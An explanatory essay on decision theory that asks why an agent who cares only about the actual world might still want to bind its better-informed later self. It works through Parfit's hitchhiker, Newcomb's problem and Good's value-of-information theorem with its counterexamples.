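# Why a decision-maker who only cares about the actual world might still want to bind its own future self

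## Why it seems odd to overrule a later self who knows more

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything relevant to the choice. Most textbook problems involve a single choice. In a harder group of problems, an agent makes two choices, learns something in between, and would like to settle the second choice when it makes the first.

The standard example goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller has run out of fuel in the desert and has no cash. A driver who is good at reading people stops, but she will take him to town only if she expects him to withdraw money there and pay her. Once he is in town, paying her will gain him nothing. If he would therefore refuse to pay, she foresees this and drives on. The ride is worth far more to him than the fare, so while he is still in the desert he would like to bind himself to pay later, whatever he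 then prefers.

That wish seems odd. The man at the cash machine will have the same aims as the man in the desert, and he will know that the driver took him, which the man in the desert does not know. The earlier self is the agent before it learns such a fact, and the later self is the same agent afterwards. The earlier self wants to overrule a later self that shares all its aims and knows more.

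### The puzzle as an argument

Set out in steps, the case against the traveller's wish runs as follows.

1. There is one real world.
2. The agent cares about what happens in that world and about nothing else.
3. The agent's values do not change between the earlier time and the later one.
4. The later self has all the information that the earlier self had, and more.
5. Of two deciders who want the same thing, the one with more information chooses at least as well, by the standards of both.
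6. So the earlier self should never want to overrule the later self.

The first premise allows the agent to be unsure which world is the real one. The second allows it to care about everyone who really exists, so it need not be selfish. The third rules out the most familiar reason for binding oneself, which is that one's appetites or tastes will change. The fourth rules out another reason, which is that one's later self will reason badly. Someone who gives her car keys to the host before her first drink expects this, but the traveller does not.

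The conclusion does not follow from premises 1 to 4 without the fifth, which seems almost too obvious to state. If two brothers share their money and one goes to the market, the other lets him choose after he has seen the fish instead of insisting on cod beforehand.

Roughly this puzzle came up in a late 2024 exchange on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long been interested in decision theory. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had proposed updateless decision theory, the rule to act as one would have planned to act before learning which situation one is in. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk who rejects that rule, asked Dai why he expected his future self to honour a commitment to it in situations where that self would be better off not doing so. Dai answered that he no longer fully endorsed the rule, and that if his later self did follow it, he would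 do so because he thought it right, not because he had committed to it.

DiGiovanni then said that he cares only about the real world. As far as he could tell, people who act as if they cared about nonexistent worlds usually justify doing so with diachronic norms, which require a person's choices at different times to fit together. He saw no independent reason to accept such norms.

Dai replied that, on those assumptions, the wish to bind one's later self "seems very puzzling" and may be a sign of a mistake, since the later self has found out more about which world is real. DiGiovanni agreed that the later self knows more but denied that this settled the matter. He wrote that the later self "has different incentives by virtue of this epistemic position". Someone already at the cash machine is better off not paying, but the earlier self has a reason to commit to paying because it is better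 off if the driver predicts payment.

Dai and DiGiovanni both accept premise 4 but disagree about premise 5. Dai's comment moves straight from "better informed" to "no sense in overriding", and DiGiovanni rejects that step. His short reply leaves a good deal unexplained. In ordinary life, learning more does not in itself give a person incentives she would have wished away beforehand, and the reply does not explain why the cash machine is different. It is also not obvious that "different incentives" are anything other than different values. Dai had already described a way in which the wish to overrule would make sense. An agent might believe in many real worlds and at each moment care only about those it could still be in, so that its values kept shifting. DiGiovanni thought it would be confusing to describe his own case in those terms.

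Dai's suspicion that something must be wrong also comes partly from his doubts about premise 1. In other comments, he argues that nobody can rule out with high confidence the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists as a real world. One of his reasons is that the collection of all computable universes may be simpler than any one of them, because a very short program can print the history of every computable universe, whereas a program for one particular universe must also contain the details that single it out. He adds that we are deeply unsure what we ought to care about, so we should give some weight to the possibility that we ought to care about all of these worlds. A reader who is persuaded by this can give up premise 1 or premise 2, and the argument then no longer applies to her. DiGiovanni finds the case for Tegmark's hypothesis unconvincing, and the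 puzzle is strongest for people who agree with him.

DiGiovanni sets out his fuller position in a blog essay he referred to during the exchange. He adopts the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, the view that what is rational for a person at a time depends only on that person's state at that time. The earlier and later selves are then two decision-makers who mostly share values but have different evidence, and there is no privileged point of view that both must accept. Each has to take the other into account much as it would another person. This makes it less surprising that one self might want to constrain the other, though it does not by itself show when the constraint would do any good.

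### The vocabulary of choice over time

An example with no predictor introduces most of the terms. A woman wants to cross a bay tomorrow and can take the ferry or the coach. She values the ferry crossing at 10 and the coach journey at 6. If the sea is rough, the ferry does not sail, and she values a day waiting on the quay at 0.

Her **credence** in a proposition is her degree of belief in it, expressed as a probability. Tonight her credence that the sea will be rough is 0.5.

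The **expected utility** of an option is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the ferry that is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and for the coach it is 6, so if she had to book tonight she would book the coach. Using expected utility does not conflict with premises 1 and 2. She believes in only one real day, and she averages over a rough sea and a calm one because she does not yet know which that day will bring.

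**Updating on evidence** means replacing one's old credences with credences conditional on what one has learned. Suppose the harbour master flies a red flag on 80 per cent of rough mornings and on 20 per cent of calm ones. If she sees the flag, her credence in a rough sea becomes

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8,

and if she sees a bare pole it becomes 0.2. The ferry is now worth 2 to her in the first case and 8 in the second. The coach is worth 6 in both.

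An **ex ante** judgment is based on what the earlier self knows before the new fact comes in. Tonight's figure of 5 for the ferry is ex ante, and it is reasonable tonight even if tomorrow's flag makes the ferry look much worse.

A **policy** is a rule saying what to do in each situation one might find oneself in. In the language of *Updateless Decision Theory*, a web article on the rule of that name, policies are functions from observations to actions. With two possible observations and two actions the woman has four of them, and she can give each an ex ante value, since she expects to see the flag on half of all mornings:

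| Policy | Ex ante expected utility |
|---|---|
| Coach, whatever the pole shows | 6 |
| Ferry, whatever the pole shows | 5 |
| Ferry if the pole is bare, coach if the flag is up | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7 |
| Coach if the pole is bare, ferry if the flag is up | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 |

The best policy is to do what she would do in the morning anyway, after looking at the pole. She has no reason tonight to constrain her later self, and doing so would leave her worse off, because a firm booking is worth at most 6. Many everyday choices are like this, which is probably why premise 5 seems so obvious.

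**Time inconsistency** occurs when the earlier self wants the later self to choose differently than it will. *Reframing LessWrong Style Decision Theory as Commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example. A blackmailer knows an embarrassing fact about you and can demand $100 for his silence. Making the threat has a small downside for him, so he makes it only if he predicts that you will pay, and his predictions are nearly perfect. Once he has made the threat, paying may well be better for you than exposure, so the later self pays. The earlier self would rather the later self refused, because the blackmailer doesn't threaten people who would refuse.

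A **predictor** is anyone who acts on an estimate of what the agent will later choose. The blackmailer and the driver in the desert are both predictors.

**Binding** is doing something now that fixes what the later self will do, whatever it then prefers. For example, before any threat arrives, the victim might give all his money to a trustee with orders never to pay a blackmailer. According to the Forum post, everyone agrees that such a step is wise if one can take it. That is right as long as the step changes what the blackmailer predicts. If the blackmailer cannot detect it and sends his threats regardless, the victim has only lost the option of paying, which would have harmed him less than the threat being carried out.

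Resolving to act in a certain way does not bind one's later self, because the later self still has to decide whether to follow through. DiGiovanni compares such an intention to declaring support for a social norm, which does not oblige anyone else to follow it.

### Newcomb's problem

The driver and the blackmailer both respond to a choice that the agent has not made yet. Philosophers have long disagreed about how an agent should reason about such people. They usually illustrate the disagreement with a problem that William Newcomb of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first analysed in print in 1969.

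An agent faces two boxes, a clear one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already forecast the choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. Suppose that her forecasts are right 99 per cent of the time, whichever way people choose, and that the agent values money in proportion to its amount.

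**Causal decision theory** is the rule to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and nothing the agent does now can change that. Let p be the agent's credence that the opaque box contains $1,000,000. Taking only that box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so a causal decision theorist takes both.

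**Evidential decision theory** is the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected utility conditional on doing it. The probability of finding the million depends on which act one conditions on, because each act is evidence of what the predictor forecast. Taking the opaque box alone is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box. The predictor can be much less accurate than this. If her accuracy is q, taking one box is better whenever q × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is true when q is above 0.5005.

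Defenders of the causal theory point out that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both boxes, whatever she saw. Defenders of the evidential theory answer that most people who take one box end up rich. Each side can explain the other's observation and doesn't regard it as decisive.

A day earlier, the predictor has not yet made a forecast, so a device that forced the causal agent to take only the opaque box would influence what she predicts. He expects $990,000 with the device and $11,000 without it, so he should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to have it installed. If nobody installs it, he takes both boxes the next day. His values have not changed, and he has learned nothing about what is in the opaque box. The only difference is that the forecast has been made and he can no longer affect it.

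The evidential agent has no use for the device in the standard problem, since it takes one box anyway. But the wish to bind is not a problem for causal decision theory alone, and the traveller would not lose it by reasoning evidentially. In a variant of the problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. An agent who sees the million is certain of it, just as the traveller in town is certain that he has had his ride. Conditional on taking one box it gets $1,000,000, and conditional on taking both it gets $1,001,000, so the evidential agent now takes both as well, and beforehand it too would have paid to be unable to. DiGiovanni, who uses this transparent version in his essay, argues that once the later self is certain what the boxes contain, there is no sense in which taking only one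 of them is better from its perspective.

### Where the argument might give way

The wish to bind arises under both theories, so any fault must lie in the premises. Premise 5 is the first to examine. A general result supports it for ordinary choices like the ferry, under conditions that can be stated and checked. The driver case then tests the same premise when somebody acts on a forecast of the later choice.

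Premise 3 needs two tests. The first is whether an agent's values have to change for it to want to bind its later self. Economists have studied governments that want to bind themselves even though their aims stay constant. The second, prompted by Dai's comment, is whether an agent whose incentives shift with its information has thereby changed its values. The hardest case for premises 1 and 2 is one in which a coin has landed one way and the agent must decide whether to make a payment that would have benefited it only if the coin had landed the other way. Premise 4 holds throughout, since none of these agents forgets anything.

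An agent with good reason to bind itself still has to find a way to do so and accept whatever it must give up in the process. If it finds no way, nothing will compel its later self to pay when it reaches the cash machine. Supporters of updateless decision theory hold that the later self should pay anyway. So do supporters of functional decision theory, which tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure.

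## Why more information normally makes for better choices

The woman who has to cross the bay does better if she looks at the flagpole before she books. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain conditions, waiting for free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. His theorem is the best support for premise 5, the claim that when two decision-makers want the same thing, the one with more information chooses at least as well.

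Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should bother to make new observations. According to the philosopher Brian Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge*, Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version of the idea on two manuscript pages in the 1920s, and Leonard Savage had proved a form of it in 1954. Savage found the result almost obvious. He explained, in a passage quoted in Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, that "the person is free to ignore the observation", so looking takes away nothing she could have had without it. But the later self will usually act on the observation, and the earlier self needs a reason to think that this will go well.

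### The proof

An agent will choose one act from a finite list. Exactly one of several findings must be true, and she can either choose now or first learn which one it is. Cr(p) is her present credence in finding p, and V(a | p) is the expected utility of act a given the credences she would have after learning p.

Suppose first that she chooses now. One of the findings is true even if she never learns which, so the expected utility of an act is the average of its values under the different findings:

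EU(a) = Σ Cr(p) × V(a | p), summing over the findings p.

She picks the act for which this average is highest. Call it a*.

Now suppose that she learns first. If she learns p, she will pick whichever act has the highest V(a | p). She does not yet know which finding she will get, so today the plan is worth

EU(learn first) = Σ Cr(p) × max V(a | p), with a fresh maximum over the acts for each p.

For any finding p, the highest V(a | p) is at least V(a* | p), because a* is one of the acts on the list. Multiplying both sides by Cr(p) and adding up over all findings preserves the inequality, so the average of the maxima is at least as great as the maximum of the averages. This is Good's theorem. Learning first is strictly better unless some single act is among the best after every finding that she thinks possible, in which case the two are equal.

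Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares this to setting taxes. A government that wants the largest total income could apply one tax regime to the whole United States, or it could give each State the regime that is best for that State. The State-by-State scheme produces at least as much income in every State, and since everyone lives in exactly one State, it produces at least as much overall. Each State corresponds to a possible finding, and the single national regime corresponds to an act chosen without the information.

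The same reasoning applies to binding. The ex ante value of a policy is again a sum with one term per finding, so the earlier self maximizes it by making each term as large as possible. The later self already does this when it picks the best act for the finding it gets. If the earlier self could write and enforce instructions for every finding, it would prescribe what the later self was going to do anyway.

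### A tip on a horse

Ahmed and Salow apply the theorem to a bet on a racehorse called Red Rum. An agent can bet $1 at even money that he will win, or not bet, and she can listen to a tipster's forecast before deciding. Ahmed and Salow use variables for the probabilities. For illustration, suppose she thinks that the tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or not, and that Red Rum's chance of winning is 80 per cent if the tipster forecasts a win and 30 per cent if he does not.

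Her credence in a win is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. If she has to decide before hearing the tip, the bet has an expected value of 0.55 × $1 − 0.45 × $1 = $0.10, so she bets.

If she listens first and hears that Red Rum will win, the bet is worth $0.80 − $0.20 = $0.60, and she takes it. If she hears that he will lose, it is worth $0.30 − $0.70 = −$0.40, and she keeps her dollar. Listening is therefore worth 0.5 × $0.60 + 0.5 × $0 = $0.30.

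The tip can still turn out badly. There is a 15 per cent chance that the tipster forecasts a loss and Red Rum wins, in which case listening costs her the dollar she would have won. But there is a 35 per cent chance that he forecasts a loss and is right, which saves her a dollar, so on average she gains the extra 20 cents. If Red Rum had a 60 per cent chance of winning even after a bad forecast, she would bet whatever she heard, and the tip would neither help nor harm her.

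### What the proof needs

Four conditions together are enough for the proof to work:

1. The later self learns exactly one of the findings, updates on it properly, and then maximizes the same utility function as the earlier self. The earlier self is certain of this.
2. The chance of each finding does not depend on what the agent will do.
3. The payoff after each finding depends only on the act the agent performs there, and not on what she would have done after some other finding.
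4. Learning has no cost of its own.

The first condition requires the agent to be certain that she will update properly, not just to do so. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, points out that an agent who will in fact update properly may still doubt it, and that she ought to, given what psychologists have found about human judgment. In his example, Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin of unknown bias. She now thinks that if the first toss lands heads, the second will land heads with probability 2/3. A mild bet on heads, which wins or loses $1, would then be worth 1/3 of a dollar. A wild bet, which wins $2 or loses $10, would be worth −$2. Ann suspects that on seeing the first toss she may overreact, become nearly sure that the second will match it, and take the wild bet. If her credence that she will overreact is ε, seeing the first toss is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε. She can expect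 0 without seeing it, so she should refuse to look when ε is above 1/7, which makes the value of looking negative.

A later self with different aims raises another problem. Kitano and Yanagita (2026), in *Acquiring irrelevant information as a commitment*, model a voter who wants to judge a candidate only on his policies but knows that on polling day she will also care about scandals. If she will then care so much that she approves any clean candidate and rejects any tainted one, no further news can change her vote once she knows whether there is a scandal. If she does not know, a hostile news feed could mix true reports to turn her against good candidates and towards bad ones. A voter who wants to guard against the worst possible feed can therefore do no better than to find out whether there is a scandal and nothing else, even though she does not want scandals to affect her vote.

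Ann and the voter want to restrain themselves for familiar reasons, which premises 3 and 4 were meant to set aside. Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger case, in which the later self makes no mistake and has the same aims. A clock without markings has a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance shows the agent where it points only to within one step, so if it points at 52, she learns that it is at 51, 52 or 53. For 60 cents she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the number is odd, or one that pays $1 if it is even. Before looking, she thinks each ticket is worth 50 cents and wants neither. If the hand is at 52, the glance leaves two odd numbers and one even number, so she buys the odd ticket and loses. Wherever the hand points, she buys the losing ticket in the same way. She therefore knows in advance that she will lose 60 cents if she looks, even though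 the look itself is free.

The proof fails here because the possible findings overlap. When the hand is at 52, "51 to 53" and "52 to 54" are both true. The example assumes that people cannot always tell what their evidence is. If they could, an agent who learned exactly "51 to 53" could infer that the hand was at 52, and Ahmed and Salow find it implausible that a glance could reveal anything so exact. They do not claim to have settled the matter, only that a principle that depends on people always knowing their evidence is not a truism.

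### Paying not to know

The proof also assumes that the agent's credences are precise and countably additive. Countable additivity means that, for any infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities, the credence that one of them is true equals the sum of the credences in each. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, credit Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld with showing in 2008 that the theorem can fail if either assumption is dropped.

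Someone violates countable additivity if she thinks that a machine has picked a positive whole number and that no number is likelier than any other. She gives each number a credence of 0, yet she is certain that the machine picked one of them. Suppose the machine has independently picked two such numbers, one red and one blue, and she thinks each is equally likely to be the larger. If she sees that the red number is 4,017, she becomes certain that the blue one is larger, because only finitely many positive whole numbers are smaller than 4,017. She will then gladly pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if blue is larger, and she would do the same whatever red number she saw. Before looking, she values that ticket at 50 cents, so she expects to lose 40 cents by looking and would pay up to that much to avoid it. The first step of the proof fails for her because it requires her present credence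 that blue is larger, which is 1/2, to be the average of the credences she might have after looking, which are all 1.

An agent's credences are imprecise if they cover a range. Wheeler, for example, would pay up to 10 euros for a ticket that pays 100 if Germany win the next World Cup, but would not sell such a ticket for less than 90. Suppose that the tournament is over and he has not heard the result. A friend who has heard it tosses a fair coin out of sight and offers to tell him whether the claim "the coin landed heads if and only if Germany won" is true. Before he hears the answer, he would happily pay 40 euros for a ticket that pays 100 on heads. If the answer is yes, heads becomes as uncertain for him as a German win, and if it is no, as uncertain as a German defeat. In both cases he will then pay no more than 10 for the ticket, so he will refuse to buy it at 40.

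Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld concluded that if a theory of rational choice should never require or permit paying to avoid free data, the only suitable theory they knew of was expected utility theory with a single, countably additive set of credences. Neth replies that even this theory does not qualify, because under it Ann should refuse to look.

### Choices that change the odds

The proof weights the findings by the agent's present credences. Those weights are right only if each finding's probability is the same whatever she does. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, uses a case called Newcomb Revelation to show what can go wrong. An agent facing Newcomb's two boxes is offered a look inside the opaque one before she chooses. The predictor knew that she would get this offer and took her response into account.

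An evidential decision theorist should refuse to look. If she looks, she will be certain of what the box contains, so she will take both boxes whatever she sees. With a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, as before, she can expect $11,000 if she looks and $990,000 if she refuses and takes one box.

Good's formula instead makes looking slightly better than refusing. If she is sure that she will refuse to look and then take one box, her credence that the opaque box is full is 0.99. Using that credence as the weight gives looking an expected value of 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000. The weight is wrong because looking would itself be strong evidence that the box is empty.

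Skyrms uses much the same case to show that the theorem fails for evidential decision theory, and he argues that it holds for causal decision theory. In his version of the causal theory, the agent considers the different ways K that the causal background to her choice might be, none of which she can affect. The expected utility of an act A is

U(A) = Σ Σ Pr(K) × Pr(C | A & K) × U(C & A & K), summing over backgrounds K and consequences C.

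Good's proof carries over if a finding tells the decision-maker only about K, meaning that it changes neither the value of any consequence nor, given K, the chance that act A leads to that consequence. In Newcomb Revelation, K is what the opaque box contains. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes whether or not she looks inside first, so looking does her no harm.

Schwarz doubts that this repair is complete. He imagines a psychologist who has worked out which of two boxes an agent would take without further information, and has put $1 in that box. Someone who saw this offers the agent a note that is 90 per cent likely to name the right box. If she doesn't read the note, she can expect to get the dollar. If she reads it, she will follow it and get the dollar only 90 per cent of the time. But before choosing, she doesn't know which box she would take, so she values each at 50 cents, and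 the proof uses that figure as the value of choosing without the note.

Skyrms's version protects a causal agent only after the forecast has been made. Before then, what he will do affects what he will find in the box, just as the traveller's later willingness to pay affects whether he reaches town.

Ordinary strategic opponents can have the same effect as a predictor. Wheeler describes a game by the economist Martin Osborne in which two players do not know which of two equally likely states they are in. If neither learns the state, the second player's best move also suits the first, and each gets 2. If the second player learns the state, she can choose a move that would give her 3 and the first player nothing. But the first player knows she has this information, so he plays a safe move, and she gets at most 1.5. Savage's remark that one is free to ignore an observation does not help her,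 because the first player does not expect her to ignore it.

### Payoffs and preferences that link the findings

In the proof, the agent can choose the best act for each finding separately. She cannot do so if, for example, someone tosses a coin and pays her on heads only if she would have handed over money on tails.

Her attitude to risk can link the findings in a similar way. Ahmed and Salow use an example from the economist Maurice Allais, in which someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. Most people would rather win $5 million on tickets 2 to 11 than $1 million on tickets 1 to 11. If both options also pay $1 million on tickets 12 to 100, the second option guarantees $1 million, while the first still pays nothing on ticket 1. Most people then prefer the guaranteed $1 million.

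Suppose a person with these preferences can find out, before choosing, whether the number is above 11. If it is, her two options pay the same as each other in each problem. If it is not, the two problems become identical, because they differed only in what happened above 11. She will then choose the same way in both, which in one of them goes against her current preference. In that problem she has a reason to refuse the information.

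Expected utility theory rules out these preferences, and its defenders point out that a bookmaker could charge her to keep her ignorant. Ahmed and Salow mention one reply, based on Hedden's time-slice rationality, that each self can be rational even if together they lose money.

### When learning has a cost

Some information is free but spoils something the agent values. In Schwarz's Crime Novel case, an agent prefers a crime novel to a biography because she enjoys the suspense, and before choosing she can read a plot summary that names the villain. Suppose the novel is worth 10 to her unspoiled and 3 spoiled, and the biography is worth 6. She gets 10 if she skips the summary, but only 6 if she reads it, because she will then choose the biography.

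Good's formula leaves out this loss. The novel is worth 10 to a reader who does not know who the villain is, whoever it is, so the formula still values it at 10 on the supposition that the butler did it. But knowing who did it ruins the book for her. A commenter on Schwarz's post suggested counting spoiled and unspoiled reads as different acts. That is reasonable, but it means that her available acts change when she learns who did it, and the proof assumes that they stay the same.

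An experiment can also change the thing it measures. *Extending Good's Theorem to experiments and not just observations* (Pruss, 2026) gives the example of a bet that a car has more than ten gallons of petrol in its tank. Starting the engine to read the gauge burns some of the petrol, and in some versions of the bet this outweighs the value of the reading.

### Making an act depend on the facts

Ahmed and Salow argue that a weaker principle holds despite both the clock case and Allais's preferences. They propose that a rational agent will make her act depend on the true answer to any question whenever she can do so freely. Someone about to bet on a coin might let her bet depend on whether it rains tomorrow. She then has four options instead of two: heads either way, tails either way, heads if it rains and tails if not, or the reverse. The first two are her original options, so the best of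 the four is at least as good as the better of those two. The argument requires only that her preferences be consistent enough for numbers to represent them.

She could make her bet depend on the coin's metal without ever learning what it is, by programming a computer to choose the bet for her. Learning first and then choosing also makes an act depend on the facts, but it is not always a good way to do so. Ahmed and Salow need two further assumptions to derive Good's theorem from their principle. The first is that the observation completely answers some question, which a glance at the clock does not do. The second is that choosing after learning the answer leads to the same result as choosing a policy beforehand, which is not true for people with Allais's preferences.

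Premise 5 combines two ideas that this principle separates. It is good for an agent's actions to depend on the facts, but that does not mean its later self should decide how they depend on them. A policy chosen in advance can respond to the facts just as closely, provided that something ensures the agent follows it. Under Good's four conditions, the earlier self gains nothing by enforcing such a policy, since the later self will follow the best policy anyway. Premise 5 holds as a general rule only under those conditions, and so does the case for never overruling a better-informed later self.

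## How a driver who predicts your choice makes binding pay

Good's theorem assumes that the chance of each finding does not depend on what the agent will do. The stranded traveller's case violates that assumption, and it is simple enough that we can calculate how much he gains by binding himself.

### Parfit's motorist

The original story is in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and promises her a great reward if she will drive him home, where he can pay her. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", Parfit's term for someone who never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him than not paying, so he knows he would break his promise. The driver can tell, and he spends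 the night in the desert.

Parfit used the story to examine the Self-interest Theory, on which each person's one supremely rational aim is that his own life go as well as possible for him. He argued that people who pursue this aim may achieve it less well than they otherwise would. Some of them are incompetent, like a thief who steals whenever he expects to get away with it and is often wrong. The motorist, by contrast, never chooses an act that is worse for him than another he could have chosen. He still fares worse than a trustworthy man would have, because the driver can detect his disposition to choose this way.

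Parfit argues that the man cannot simply decide to keep his promise in order to get home, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. To make that decision, the man must believe that he will sometimes act against his own interests, and Parfit stipulates that he would believe this only if it were true. The stipulation rules out the possibility that he talks himself into a sincere promise, rides home and then breaks it. He must therefore actually change what he will do at his front door before the driver decides whether to take him.

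### The face-reader and the cash machine

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI, later retold the story with higher stakes. His traveller will soon die of thirst. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who spent his career studying fleeting facial expressions, and both men are perfectly selfish and reason perfectly. The fare is $100 from a cash machine in the early wording quoted on LessWrong's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* page, and $1,000 in a later article, *Parfit's Hitchhiker* (Yudkowsky, 2016). The driver does not want to chase the money through a small claims court, so he asks whether the traveller can honestly say that he will pay. He may also ask whether the traveller has thought through what he will do in town, and watch his face as he answers.

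*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which sets out the theory of that name, keeps the $1,000 fare and values the rescue at $1,000,000. The case below uses those figures and the woman driver from the earlier version.

The traveller wants to reach town and would also like to keep his money. The driver wants the fare. If the trip costs her $500 in petrol and time, it is worth making only if she thinks he is more likely than not to pay. His gratitude in the desert matters to her only as evidence of what he will do at the cash machine.

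If she takes him to town, he will know once he is there that he is safe. He will then have $1,000,000 if he walks away and $999,000 if he pays. Nothing he does at the machine can put him back in the desert. He will never meet the driver again, nobody will hear of what he did, and he doesn't value keeping promises for its own sake, so he does better to refuse.

In the desert, the traveller can foresee that he will refuse to pay, so he cannot honestly say that he will. The driver sees this in his face and leaves. A man who sincerely but wrongly expected to pay might have got the lift. The traveller is stranded because he cannot hide what Yudkowsky calls his "helpless knowledge" of his own later choice.

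The traveller's selfishness makes the story simple, but the reasoning does not depend on it. Another traveller might plan to send the $1,000 to famine relief because he thinks that is a far better use of it than paying a well-off motorist. Like the selfish traveller, he wishes in the desert that he were going to pay the driver, but prefers not to once he is in town.

*Functional Decision Theory* treats the case as equivalent to Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The lift corresponds to the $1,000,000, and the fare to the $1,000 that the agent must leave behind on seeing both boxes full. The paper discusses why some philosophers would pay the driver but still take both boxes. One suggestion is that the most vivid image is death in the desert in one story and the money in the second box in the other. Another is that the driver's story has moral overtones. The second is probably the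 larger influence, because most people feel that they owe something to someone who has saved their life, and no such feeling arises with the boxes.

### What binding is worth

Let p be the probability that the driver reads the traveller correctly, whether or not he is going to pay, and suppose that she takes him exactly when she thinks that he will. Count being left in the desert as 0. A traveller who has bound himself to pay reaches town with probability p, so he expects

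p × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = p × $999,000.

A traveller who stays free will refuse to pay, and he reaches town only if the driver misreads him. He expects

(1 − p) × $1,000,000.

The first figure is larger than the second when p is above 1,000,000 / 1,999,000, or about 0.50025.

| Driver's accuracy p | Bound traveller expects | Free traveller expects | Gain from binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $499,500 | $500,000 | −$500 |
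| 0.6 | $599,400 | $400,000 | $199,400 |
| 0.9 | $899,100 | $100,000 | $799,100 |
| 1 | $999,000 | $0 | $999,000 |

While still in the desert, he should be willing to pay up to this gain for a way to bind himself. If the driver is right nine times in ten, that is $799,100.

The threshold is so close to one half because the fare is tiny compared with the value of the rescue. If the rescue is worth V and the fare is c, a motorist gains by binding himself when the driver's accuracy, p, is above V / (2V − c). Parfit's motorist faced an unpleasant night rather than death, and he had offered a great reward, so his threshold is higher. If avoiding the night is worth $1,500 to him and the reward is $1,000, he gains by binding himself only if the driver is right more than 75 per cent of the time.

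These sums give no weight to any world the traveller believes is unreal. This is clearest when the driver never errs, because the traveller is then certain that he will live and be $1,000 poorer if he binds himself, and that he will die if he doesn't. By the time he pays at the cash machine, he has already been rescued, in the same world and on the same day.

If the driver is fallible, the traveller does not know what she will predict, so he averages over the possibilities, as the woman crossing the bay averaged over rough and calm seas. A driver who is right nine times in ten will leave one bound traveller in ten behind, although he would have paid. Binding himself is an ordinary gamble that sometimes fails, and someone who fully accepts premises 1 and 2 can have good reason to take it.

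### Where Good's proof goes wrong

The important thing the traveller learns is that he is in town. In Good's proof, this finding would have a fixed weight, w. Planning to refuse would then be worth w × $1,000,000 and planning to pay w × $999,000, so refusing would be better for any w above 0. The later self reasons this way with w equal to 1, and he is right about the choice in front of him.

In the desert, however, w depends on the plan. It is p for a traveller who will pay and 1 − p for one who will refuse. If p is 0.9, planning to refuse saves the traveller $1,000 on reaching town but cuts the chance of getting there from 90 per cent to 10 per cent.

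The comparison of Good's theorem to a tax system has the same fault, because it works only if no one moves away. If a State's tax system drove nine tenths of its residents out of the country, total earnings could fall even though each person who remained earned a little more.

Binding is worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to the traveller even though only one of Good's conditions fails. The others all hold. He will know for certain whether he is in town, and his values will not have changed. What he gets in town will depend only on what he does there, and he gives up nothing to find out where he is.

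Premise 5, which favours the better-informed decider, is true of the choice at the cash machine taken by itself, because even the earlier self would prefer a free rescue to one that costs $1,000. But the earlier self is choosing between plans, and each plan affects his chance of reaching the machine to carry it out. The later self is better informed because he knows that the driver took him, and his own readiness to pay helped bring that about.

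### When binding gains nothing

The driver need not be equally good at recognizing both kinds of traveller. Let a be the chance that she takes someone who will pay, and b the chance that she takes someone who will not. Binding is then worth

a × $999,000 − b × $1,000,000 = (a − b) × $1,000,000 − a × $1,000.

All of the gain from binding comes from the difference between a and b. If the driver cannot read faces and takes half of all travellers, a and b are equal, so binding costs the traveller an expected $500. The same is true if she reads faces perfectly but tosses a coin to decide whom to help. If she helps everyone, binding costs him the full $1,000.

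She may even read faces fairly well, and use what she sees sensibly, without leaving a gap. Suppose that she is right about 60 per cent of travellers of each kind, and that she believes only one traveller in ten would pay. When she reads someone as honest, her credence that he will pay rises to

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 0.14.

This is far below the one half she needs to cover her costs, so she drives past everyone. If she believed instead that nine in ten travellers would pay, an unfavourable reading would lower her credence only to about 0.86, and she would take everyone. The threshold of 0.50025 applies to a driver who acts on her readings. A driver with strong opinions about travellers in general will act on them only if they are very accurate.

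*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) suggests that part of a realistic predictor's skill in Newcomb's problem would presumably be working out which decision method each person uses. If everyone were perfectly rational, they would all make the same choice, and predicting it would be trivial. Similarly, a driver who is sure that every traveller is selfish and free to refuse doesn't need to look at anyone's face, so a traveller who has bound himself must find some way to show her that he is an exception.

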